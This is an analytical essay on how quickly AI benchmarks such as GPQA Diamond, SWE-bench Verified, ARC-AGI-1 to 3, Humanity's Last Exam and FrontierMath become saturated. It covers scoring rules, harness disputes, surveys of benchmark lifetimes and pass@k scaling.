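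GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were meant to be impossible for a clever person to answer by searching the web. Guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4 Turbo, released two weeks before the benchmark, scored 42% when Epoch AI tested it. It is slightly uncertain when a model first passed 80%, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a top score of 80% that is rounded. Epoch AI also lists scores of 66% and 77% for that model, presumably with different amounts of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% a month after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released.

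SWE-bench Verified tests models on practical software work rather than exam questions. Each of its 500 tasks is a real bug report or request from a public software project, and the model must find and change the right part of a large codebase so that a set of tests passes. Developers had already removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. In Kaliaperumal's series, the best score rises from 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 85.1% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The series mixes developers' own figures with independent ones, so differences of a few points between neighbouring entries may come from the harness.

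Humanity's Last Exam has not yet been solved. Experts in many fields wrote the questions, and the organisers kept those that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low scores at the start. The organisers intended it to be the last academic test of its kind that AI would need. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, gives scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra, 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 63.6% for Claude Opus 5. The best of these three Claude models is only 1.2 points ahead of the oldest, which came out about three months earlier. During the same summer, the record on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% to more than 60%. Astra set that record but trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's lead on one test may be a poor guide to how it does on another.

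### Puzzles that need no knowledge

Unlike exams, the three ARC-AGI tests require almost no knowledge to solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, describes their aim in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

In ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet expected the test to last because each task has its own rule, which leaves nothing to memorise, and two or three examples are too few for the usual statistical learning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first contest in 2020 scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and that approach dominated for three more years. Simply making language models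 larger helped very little. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% by training its model further on each task's examples during the test.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and, with a huge computing budget, 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Dating solutions by announcement instead of release would shorten the wait for GPQA Diamond by two or three months and for ARC-AGI-1 by about a year. The ARC-AGI-1 gap is so large because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the version it had announced. The released version scored 53.0% at medium effort, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro was among the first released models to score above 80%.

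ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It keeps its predecessor's grids but combines several rules in one task, so people need about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0%, and the test's makers regard anything below 5% as noise. *ARC-AGI-2*, a list of published results on the site There's AI For That, shows GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at 83.3% and GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on 23 April.

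The foundation doubts that these scores reflect reasoning alone. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the correct solutions. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC tasks assign to them, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. It may still be good at such puzzles, but the year that ARC-AGI-2 lasted is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models learn to handle unfamiliar problems.

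### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of at most five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

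The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public who had not seen it before, and kept it only if at least two of them completed it. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and were made different from them so that it would be difficult to train for them. Official scores for frontier models are based on 55 of the private games.

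The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, it scores

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a cap for models that are much faster than people, and zero if it doesn't finish. The baseline comes from the middle of the field among players who completed the level. Later levels carry more weight, and a run on a level ends once the model has used five times as many actions as a typical person.

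The score therefore depends on how many actions a model takes, and isn't simply the share of games it can solve. A model that finished every level would score 25% if it took twice the human number of actions, and 4% if it finished just within the limit. A score below 1% therefore means that the model finishes almost none of the levels that matter to the score. A human score of 100% is also a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

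In the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, the highest-scoring models developed as follows.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Two other new models did not raise the record in the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 managed some early levels but then pursued the wrong sub-goal, according to an ARC Prize announcement that szatkus (2026) reposted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

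GPT-5.6 Sol was the first frontier model to complete one of the games in the foundation's tests. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto writes that the model usually understood how a game worked but couldn't combine what it had learned into a long plan. He called the 7.8% score both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and noted that if the trend on the chart continued, the benchmark would be saturated at the end of the year. He thought that reaching 50% would depend more on better scaffolding around the model than on higher intelligence.

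ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 quadrupled the record 15 days later, even though the foundation had time to test it at only one level of effort. Some of this gain may be specific to the genre. Kaliaperumal reports that Opus 5 did no better than two other models, within statistical error, on an independent set of puzzles called Witness. One would expect this result if Anthropic had trained the model on similar games.

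### Two scores for one model

OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it announced GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score but also reports the 62.7% above. The same model got both scores, which differ because of what it could remember in each case.

A model typically reasons at length in private before it replies. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after each action, so the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the reasoning between actions and condenses the older part of the game's record when the record gets too long.

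OpenAI had argued for these settings in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game from scratch on every turn, and that the official harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Enabling the two settings fixed both problems and raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text.

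The effect on Astra was larger. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, because the model didn't keep repeating work.

The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with earlier models, because GPT-5.6's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% also come from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table listed 99.9% next to those two scores and mentioned the different harness in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the different harness.

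Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter can be compared with GPT-5.6's 38.3%, since both runs kept the reasoning and condensed the history. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because GPT-5.6 played the easier public games. Astra is far ahead of the model OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier whichever harness is used, though the size of the gap depends on the harness.

The foundation and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. The foundation argues that a general system should cope with the minimal interface, and that a shared interface treats all developers alike. OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet largely accepted this reply. He would exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can switch on, provided that testers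 report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both results.

Harnesses built for the games need a separate rule. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Much of the success evidently came from the people who wrote the harness, and it didn't carry over to games they hadn't anticipated.

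The five-month wait in the table depends on accepting results from the Provider Adapter, because Astra did not reach 80% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several later models above 96%, including GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November, but doesn't state which harness they used. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it can't be showing only Standard scores.

### Whether people would stay more efficient

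The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It thought a model might eventually finish the games, but only after trying far more actions than a person needs. The scoring formula reflects this expectation by heavily penalising unnecessary actions.

Astra proved the prediction wrong. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Programs that search by brute force still waste actions, but ARC Prize concludes that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people do once they understand how a game works, a more all-or-nothing pattern than it had assumed.

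The baseline is the median player among those who completed a level, so the result doesn't show that Astra beats the best humans. It also compares only actions, not cost. Testers received about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed, whereas Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game.

### Why progress looks sudden, and where it stops

On several of these benchmarks, scores stayed flat for a long time, then rose steeply and levelled off. On ARC-AGI-1, the flat period lasted about four years. On GPQA Diamond, the best score in Epoch AI's data rose by 30 points in nine months, from 54% in June 2024 to 84% in March 2025, and then by about 12 points in the following 17 months. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern less well because its fast rise paused in the second half of 2025 and then resumed. GSM8K has too few dated scores here to show a pattern.

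Steady improvement can produce this shape by itself. Kaliaperumal fits a line to the odds of solving a SWE-bench Verified task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and finds that they grow about 5.8-fold a year. A series of models that started at 1% and improved at that rate would score 5.5% after one year, then 25%, 66%, 92% and 98.5% in the following years. Most of the gain comes in the third and fourth years.

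Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than on SWE-bench. They went from 0.50% to 62.7% in a little over five months, which would have taken 3.3 years at the SWE-bench rate. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough. ARC-AGI-3 also squares efficiency, which can exaggerate a rise, as strict pass/fail scoring did in the debate experiment. But the squaring explains only a small part of the jump if, as ARC Prize reports, models mostly either understand a game or don't, because few levels then end with a poor but non-zero efficiency.

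When models score near the top of a benchmark, their remaining errors may come from faults in the test. On MMLU, o1's 91.8% was already close to the highest score that the faulty questions allow. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have scored exactly 98.5% since June 2026, and none has scored higher. All ten probably fail the same one or two tasks, which are either unusually hard or defective, since the scores would vary if chance decided the last few points. Faulty tasks don't limit scores on ARC-AGI-3 in this way, because people completed every game before it was included and a program checks whether the player has won.

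The ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam could be much lower. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the official answers to about 29% of its chemistry and biology questions conflict with published research, though the exam's makers put the rate lower. If 29% of the answers across the whole exam were wrong, the ceiling would be 71%, below the 80% threshold in the table.

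## What surveys of many benchmarks show

Eight famous benchmarks are too few to show whether models solve tests faster than they used to. Three surveys cover between 52 and 3,765 benchmarks each. Two record only each benchmark's status at the time of the survey, and the third has dates but no measure of how hard the tests were. None directly measures the time between models failing a test and later models solving it. But the surveys do show how benchmarks stop being useful and why a list of benchmark lifetimes is easy to misread.

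### When the best models score alike

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. For each benchmark, they analysed 14 properties, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data are public.

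They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and those models are close to the highest score that anyone could expect. To measure this, they compare the best model with the fifth-best. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and *n* is the number of questions, then

SE = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

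saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone could produce. The index is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a hypothetical benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Multiplying each score by its error rate gives 0.0736 and 0.1056, which add up to 0.1792. Dividing the sum by √400, or 20, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.095. The gap of 0.04 between the scores is 0.42 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.42²), or 0.84, and the benchmark is saturated.

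| Questions | Best model | Fifth-best model | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92% | 88% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 88% | 0.41 |
| 400 | 92% | 80% | 0.29 |
| 400 | 2% | 1% | 0.93 |

The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with *n* the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. Using *n* would lower the index of the invented benchmark from 0.84 to 0.03. The index of MATH-500, a real set of 500 competition problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, would fall from 0.92 to 0.14.

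The researchers sorted benchmarks into five bands, from very low to very high saturation. When they switched to *n*, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

### Age, size and secrecy

With the researchers' own settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, and 14 of those score at least 0.9. The saturated share rises from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The sample may understate the effect of age because the old benchmarks in it are mostly ones that lasted. A benchmark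 that models solved and developers dropped before 2022 could hardly have appeared in five later reports.

The other consistent predictor is size. Larger tests are less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index even when the scores are identical. The advice to write more questions is still sound, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Many test-makers keep their questions private so that models cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If secrecy halved a benchmark's chance of being saturated, from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. A study with so few private benchmarks could therefore easily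 miss a large benefit.

Benchmarks seem to last longer when experts write the questions. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and the researchers cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as two that had long remained unsaturated. Expert design only delayed saturation on ARC-AGI-1, where ten models are now tied at 98.5%. Multilingual tests also looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. Multiple-choice tests were no less durable than tests with open-ended answers.

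### Saturated tests and solved tests

A test on which the best model scores 2% and the fifth-best 1% has an index of 0.93, although every model fails almost all of it. Akhtar and colleagues would call such a test stagnated, not saturated, because the scores are far below the ceiling. But their index doesn't separate the two cases, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep questions out of training data, has an index of 0.99 because the leading models' scores are nearly equal, even though the top scores are only about 79%.

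*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks and two question-answering tests with more ambiguous questions were also saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the right answer to such tasks depends on information missing from the prompt, such as the reader's taste, so no model can reach 100%. The scores would look the same if current models shared a weakness that a later model will overcome, and scores from a single point in time aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

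Low scores can also mislead, because the test may be nearly solved. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. One benchmark had a reported score of 32.3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol averaged more than 87% on the questions that the experts kept. Those questions may be easier than the rest, so the true score on the whole benchmark is unknown. But in many of the excluded cases, the model's solution was right and the official answer was wrong.

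Models with the same score can also differ a lot in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected newer models' correct solutions to them. A judge model compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. The error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. The method worked badly in early 2025, when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, so it may fail just when models improve in a new way.

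### Two simpler counts

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) instead uses a fixed threshold, counting a benchmark as passed if any model had scored at least 80%. It covers 52 benchmarks collected from official publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to August 2025. Models had passed 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024. The remaining two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older tests of video understanding.

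A threshold and the saturation index can give different results. LiveBench, at about 79%, falls just short of the 80% threshold but is almost completely saturated by the index. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has high top scores in Majumdar's data but relatively low saturation. A threshold is better for judging whether models can do a task, while the index is better for choosing a test to compare next month's models.

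Deveci and Ataman overstate their own result when they write that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025. Ten of those benchmarks were unsolved and at most 27 were solved, so more than a quarter were still unsolved. They also found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. If a developer drops a benchmark for some other reason before its models reach 80%, the benchmark will stay on the unsolved list whatever later models can do.

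In the largest and oldest survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, mostly from before general-purpose chatbots. They plotted the record score over time for the 654 benchmarks that had at least five entries spanning a year or more. Some benchmarks use several scoring rules, so there were 1,079 curves. In 460 of them the record rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

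Ott and colleagues noted that a flat curve could mean that the technology had stalled, the test had reached its ceiling, or researchers had lost interest. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation and that this had become more pronounced in recent years, but that progress on particular tasks followed no clear pattern and was prone to unexpected bursts.

### The claim that benchmarks fall ever faster

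Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, says that tests intended to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". The same chapter says that harder tests stay useful for "only a few years". In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two people who build benchmarks, the host suggests that most tests now last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replies that GPQA lasted about two years, even though reasoning models arrived during that time.

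The best-known evidence for the claim that models master each new benchmark faster is a 2021 chart from Dynabench, a platform for tests that keep changing as models improve. The chart's lines, which track models' progress toward human performance, get steeper with successive benchmarks. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) updates the chart and explains its scale, which puts the best score in the paper that introduced a benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0. On this scale, models saturated the language test GLUE within a year and SuperGLUE, which was meant to last longer, even sooner. The lines for the next generation of benchmarks were slightly less steep, so even this source doesn't show unbroken acceleration. They were less steep partly because the benchmarks were much harder and partly because testers had begun to give models few or no examples to learn from.

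The scaling also hides how far below human performance models started. If models gain ten percentage points a year on every test, they take five years to match people on a benchmark where they start 50 points behind, and one year on a benchmark where they start ten points behind. Both lines run from −1 to 0, so the second is five times as steep, although the models improved at the same rate.

### Tests aimed at what models can't yet do

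Benchmark makers usually check what current models can do before they publish. The makers of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, discarded candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, according to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024). They then wrote more questions modelled on those that remained. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions similarly. Burnham recommends trying tasks on current models first, and says any useful task a model still can't do after half a day of effort could become a benchmark.

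The abilities of current models set a lower limit on how difficult a new benchmark can usefully be. The upper limit often depends on what people can do, since somebody has to write the questions and know the answers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes traditional benchmarks as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within several hours. As models approach expert level, the range between the two limits narrows, and this alone can shorten the time models take to solve new benchmarks.

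The time models take to solve new benchmark tasks can fall even if models improve at a constant pace. Suppose tasks have difficulty levels from 1 to 100, where 100 is the hardest task that experts can do, and models advance one level a month. When models are at level 40, test-makers choose tasks spread evenly between there and level 100, so the average task is at level 70 and takes 30 months to solve. Forty months later, models are at level 80, and the average new task is at level 90 and takes ten months, two thirds less than before.

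Test-makers can avoid the upper limit by using problems that no expert has solved, as Epoch AI does with open problems in mathematics. They can also look for tasks well below expert level that models still fail. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Waits may get longer again on tests like these, but they would be as poor a measure of the overall pace of progress as the shorter waits were.

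Filtering also makes the starting score understate the model's ability. Suppose test-makers try 1,000 questions once each on a model that always answers 500 of them correctly, never answers 300 correctly, and gets each of the remaining 200 right half the time. They discard the 600 or so it got right and publish the other 400. The model's starting score is zero, but if it took the test again it would get about 50 questions right, or 12.5%, which an observer could mistake for progress.

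The filter also selects questions that exploit weaknesses specific to the model that test-makers used. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that tests filtered this way are harder for all models but tend to be hardest for the one that did the filtering. A different model may therefore do better immediately without being more capable overall.

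Some errors work in the opposite direction. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI has been developing MirrorCode, in which a model must reproduce an existing program without seeing its source code. Models solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Anyone who measures waits from publication will miss these very short ones or record them as zero.

### Benchmarks missing from the record

Only 51% of the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data have results from three or more dates, and the curves described above cover 17%. Among datasets that first appeared in 2018, the most popular fifth or so were used in as many papers as all the rest combined. Nobody knows how long models would have taken to solve the neglected benchmarks. The lifetimes people quote come from benchmarks that developers tried hard to beat. If developers try harder now than they did ten years ago, the time models take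 to solve a benchmark will have shortened partly for that reason.

Results are missing even for benchmarks that people did use. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that their data source included only about a third of record-setting results. A missing result can make a solved benchmark look unsolved, or make it seem to have been solved later than it was.

The most recent benchmarks cause the censoring problem described earlier. None of the 15 unsolved benchmarks from 2025 in Deveci and Ataman's survey could have been more than eight months old, so averaging only the solved ones would make that year's benchmarks look unusually quick to solve.

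Akhtar and colleagues' figures include unsaturated tests too, but they don't show how quickly tests become saturated. Benchmarks less than two years old were saturated almost as often as those more than five years old, which would fit with newer tests becoming saturated faster. But the index can be high from a test's first day, because top models can score alike on a new test, including when they all do badly.

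### Data that could settle the question

To tell whether models are improving faster or newer benchmarks start closer to what models can already do, researchers would need to measure the gap between each benchmark and the best models at its release, then compare benchmarks with equal gaps. If models took 12 months to close a gap of a given size in 2023 and six months in 2026, progress would have sped up. If they took 12 months both times but newer benchmarks started with smaller gaps, the smaller gaps alone would explain why benchmarks were solved sooner. Researchers would also have to track every benchmark from its launch, including neglected and unsolved ones, and use a measure of difficulty that did not depend on which models had failed the test.

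Akhtar and colleagues have data from only one point in time and call for data that follow benchmarks over time. Ott and colleagues have dates but no common measure of difficulty, and their data end in 2022. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that benchmarks stop distinguishing between models after scores pass 90%, which happens at different times for different benchmarks. The set of useful tests therefore keeps changing, which makes comparisons over many years difficult.

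In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid that obstacle by comparing thousands of open-weight models on the same six benchmarks. They estimated the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of training computation. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, that score changed little from one period to the next on four of the benchmarks, but it kept rising on hard mathematics problems. Whether progress has sped up may therefore depend on the subject. However, the study can't show whether the time needed to solve a test has changed, because it holds computation constant and much of the progress at the frontier comes from using more of it.

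The closest match is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In principle, subtracting the best model's ability from a new benchmark's difficulty gives the benchmark's head start over the models. But the estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, where few models have scored well, and the researchers think they have probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are. That would make recent head starts look too large, and models that closed them quickly would seem to be speeding up even if they were not. The paper uses the scale to track the models and does not compare how long benchmarks last before models solve them.

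## From solved once to solved reliably

A benchmark score can double because models solve new problems, or because they more often solve problems they used to get right only occasionally. Epoch AI can partly separate the two on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, because it tracks which problems any model has solved in any run.

The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that more than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, and the leading models solved less than 2% of it when it came out in November 2024. Its original 300 problems fall into three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad questions to exploratory research that a new doctoral student might do. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdocs. Each author spent some weeks on a small piece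 of research and condensed it into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI published ten of the easier problems and two from Tier 4 as samples, and official scores use the rest.

A model taking the test can reason at length and run Python code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The reasoning doesn't affect the score.

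### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, the best score in a single run of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 was 29%. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted how many it solved at least once.

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
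| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5's gains shrank by about one point with each doubling of the number of runs. Burnham extended this pattern, which leaves only about half a point to gain, and concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. Some earlier experiments had suggested that each doubling adds the same number of points, in which case a model would eventually solve everything given enough runs.

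As a check, Burnham picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have a 1-in-50 chance per attempt on many of the remaining problems, but it could still have a much smaller chance. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step solution in which the model gets each step right half the time. The model would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Each of the ten problems had received 132 attempts in total, which would give the model only a 12% chance of solving such a problem at least once.

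Burnham also pooled these results with 95 other runs from Epoch AI's files, which covered models by several developers. Together the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same ones. When Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, at least two groups had solved 140 of the 165 problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

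Burnham estimated how far this pool could get with unlimited attempts by adding about one point for further runs of GPT-5, six for ChatGPT Agent and six for all the others. The total is 70%, which Burnham called guesswork. It is deliberately generous because it assumes that no two of these groups would newly solve the same problem.

### Why a rare success matters

Burnham's reason for counting rare successes is that a model that can sometimes find the right ideas is likely to have a successor that finds them reliably. This is plausible because developers often train a model by letting it attempt problems with known answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Kazdan and colleagues point out that training on a difficult problem requires enough attempts for at least one to succeed. Even a 1% success rate therefore gives the developer something to reinforce, given enough attempts.

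The argument does not hold for questions that can be answered by guessing. Someone who takes a multiple-choice test with four options per question 32 times, answering at random, will get 99.99% of the questions right at least once. FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is practically impossible.

Models can still reach a correct answer through incomplete reasoning. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, models had already solved three of its problems, but according to 量子位 those solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who works on analytic combinatorics, found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A shortcut that works once will probably work again, so these successes predict later scores, but they are weaker evidence that a later model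 could prove the result. The same habit seems to cause failures on another problem, whose author thinks models go wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it, when the truth is more subtle.

### How fast extra attempts run out

Several papers work out mathematically how the share of solved problems grows with the number of attempts. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. On a whole benchmark, most of the problems still unsolved after *k* attempts are ones with a success rate below roughly 1/*k*, so further progress depends on how many problems have rates close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that pass@*k* follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates also follows one near zero. In the notation of *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), if the density of problems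 with success rate *p* is about *c* *p*^(α − 1) when *p* is small, then for large *k*

1 − pass@*k* ≈ *c* Γ(α) *k*^(−α)

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is just a number once α is fixed. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then α is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), which is 3% after 32 attempts. If α is 0.25, because more of the problems are nearly impossible, it takes 16 times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share.

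*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gets the same kind of curve by assuming that failure rates follow a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also covers benchmarks where almost no tasks have success rates near zero. On these benchmarks, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of *k*.

All these curves eventually reach 100%, because under them every problem has some chance of being solved. But the first doubling reduced the number of problems GPT-5 had left unsolved by about 8%, and the last reduced it by less than 3%. With a power law that approaches 100%, the reduction would eventually be the same fraction each time. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 had no chance of solving some of the problems.

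If a fixed share of problems is impossible and a power law describes the rest, each doubling adds a constant fraction of the previous doubling's gain. For GPT-5 that fraction is about 73%, judging by the first and last gains in the table. All further doublings together would then add four points, bringing GPT-5 to about 50%, close to Burnham's estimate.

The two methods give very different estimates for ChatGPT Agent. It went from 27% in one run to 49% in 16, with successive gains of 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. Burnham's rule assumes each gain is a point smaller than the last, which leaves another six points to gain. Assuming instead that each gain is 83% of the last fits these four numbers just as well, but leaves another 20. The ceiling for GPT-5 looks fairly solid, but the 70% for the whole pool depends heavily on an assumption about how the gains shrink, which can't be tested with 16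 runs.

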